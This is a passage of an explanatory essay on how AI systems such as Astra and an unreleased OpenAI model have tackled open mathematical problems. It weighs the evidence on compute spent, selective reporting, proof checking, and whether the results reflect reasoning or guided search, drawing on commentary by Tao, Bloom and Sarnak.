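Spending more helped a little. Across all attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000, about 11 times the cost of the main run, and the number of solved problems rose from two to five. But Astra failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, which puts its average success rate on them below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. It solved a few problems reliably and most of the others not at all, at least within these budgets, whereas guessing with a small and similar chance of success on every problem would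 have scattered its successes thinly over many of them. Some attempts may also have failed because translating a proof into Lean is difficult. An earlier AI proof about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Bloom's summaries describe some of the methods. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers can't be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. With powers of two, the largest number is half of 2ⁿ, and the best earlier construction lowered this to about 22%. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough. Trying out sets one by one couldn't have proved this, because each new example only lowers the record. Astra instead constructed an infinite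 sequence of matrices that yield suitable sets.

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is about networks of n points. It claims that if a network has more than (k − 2)n/2 connections, it contains every possible tree with k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. Bloom calls Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It considers all the ways to list the points in order and, for each list, counts the later points that are connected to the first. If the network has m connections, the total is

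2m(n − 1)!.

Induction then shows that if some tree is missing, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing the total and this bound by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a network with more connections than this must contain the tree. This counting argument proves the result without searching through networks, as the colouring argument does for the domino puzzle.

So the proof is reasoning in the procedural sense, but it doesn't show how many other counts Astra tried first, and two of its three attempts found nothing. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The model wasn't just reproducing one memorised path, and nobody had published a solution for it to memorise. Adamczewski and Bloom are more cautious about originality, noting that a small change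 in a known method may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones.

These results were soon out of date. By 29 October 2026, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published that release on 6 October 2026. It contains 722 manuscripts by an unnamed, unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most of them came from one fixed procedure and took on average about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

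If that figure is right, it rules out blind search. At 100 tokens a second, one chain of reasoning produces about a million tokens in three hours. Even if ChatGPT Pro ran a thousand chains at once, it could try only about 22 million candidates of 50 tokens each. Trying that many can supply about 24 bits of the information needed to specify a proof, and even a one-page proof takes thousands of bits. Nearly all of the guidance therefore has to come from the model and the problem statement. The figure doesn't rule out a long guided search among plausible ideas.

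The average also leaves out information needed for the test. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly 9% of them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company released only the results it considered significant enough, so the 9% isn't a success rate. If each of the other problems took as much computation as a published one, the model did about 32 hours of thinking per published result instead of three. OpenAI has not published its prompts or said which problems the model failed to solve.

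Some well-known results cost far more than the average. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars' worth of computation on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Two mathematicians who had been working on one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas and then about $15 million of computation. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies the allegations. If the allegations are true, people supplied part of the guidance, and the result is weaker evidence about the model.

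The correctness of many manuscripts is also uncertain. Only 127 of the 372 solved problems came with a computer-checked proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI soon withdrew or amended several papers. One mathematician told Information Age that a paper on a favourite problem was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

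Mathematicians have so far commented more on the importance of the results than on the methods. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved the new result related to the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal". The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science said the model had "solved entire research programmes". Before the release, a group of Fields medallists had warned that using open problems as benchmarks could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. Their warning was about how companies use the problems, and it doesn't establish that the proofs lack new ideas.

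Many of the papers run to over 100 pages, and OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten groups of results. *Calabi-Yau at 50*, an essay from November 2026, says mathematicians around the world were still trying to digest the release. Even a complete proof omits the failed attempts, which a reader would need to measure how much the model searched.

It also matters who chose the problem. In August, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by Astra. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then said that his company's publicly available Claude Fable had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. This is a company's claim about its own product, but if it holds up, part of Astra's apparent lead came from OpenAI having tried it on the right problems.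 Knowing that a problem is solvable is a hint, and if 372 problems in 4,000 are solvable, that hint provides about 3.4 bits of information.

### Tao's "artificial general cleverness"

In December 2025, before most of these results, Tao proposed the term "artificial general cleverness" for what such systems do, which is to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat improvised means. Those means might involve chance or brute-force computation, be impossible to interpret, or go back to similar tricks in the training data. Strict checking would filter out the failures. Tao thought this cleverness was becoming real, but doubted that current tools could reach genuine artificial general intelligence. He compared the effect to a magic trick that loses its wonder once you know how it works.

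This comes close to describing guided search with a verifier, and it fits the systems of 2025 well. It is less successful at separating cleverness from intelligence. Human mathematicians also adapt known tricks, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques. People also need trial and error to solve problems. In a podcast interview with Patel, Tao discussed how Johannes Kepler spent years fitting the planets' orbits to the five Platonic solids, found that the theory was off by about 10%, and eventually arrived at ellipses. Tao thinks trying out ideas like this is an important part of science, as long as an equal amount of verification accompanies it.

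Tao has since raised his estimate of what the tools can do. In September 2026 he signed the Fields medallists' declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which accepts that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. In *Math 2.0* (2026), his slides for an October lecture, he writes that anyone with enough computation and access to frontier models can now get solutions to many open problems once thought difficult, often without special expertise. But he adds that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure".

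He attributes the progress to three features of mathematics that most other subjects lack: computers can check proofs, the work needs no contact with the physical world, and good data are plentiful. A verifier makes search possible and the data guide it, so his explanation is compatible with both reasoning and search. If he is right, the same systems may not do equally well where nobody can check the answer. In his August essay, Tao notes that it is hard to see how current tools solve problems, especially when a company keeps a model's workings secret.

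The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed an experiment that would show more about what a system can do without borrowed ideas. In his "AlphaZero Test", which the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes, a theorem prover has to settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. The conjecture is that when you multiply out x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴ and so on, the coefficient of xᵖ is at most 2p^(11/2) in absolute value for every prime p. Pierre Deligne proved it in the 1970s with deep theory that mathematicians had developed largely for other purposes.

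To pass, a system would have to invent a substitute for that theory or find a route that people missed. The test wouldn't be fair with today's language models, because they were trained on the theory. Deleting the papers from a model's computer wouldn't remove their content from its weights, so a fair test would require training a new system without them, much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero without human games.
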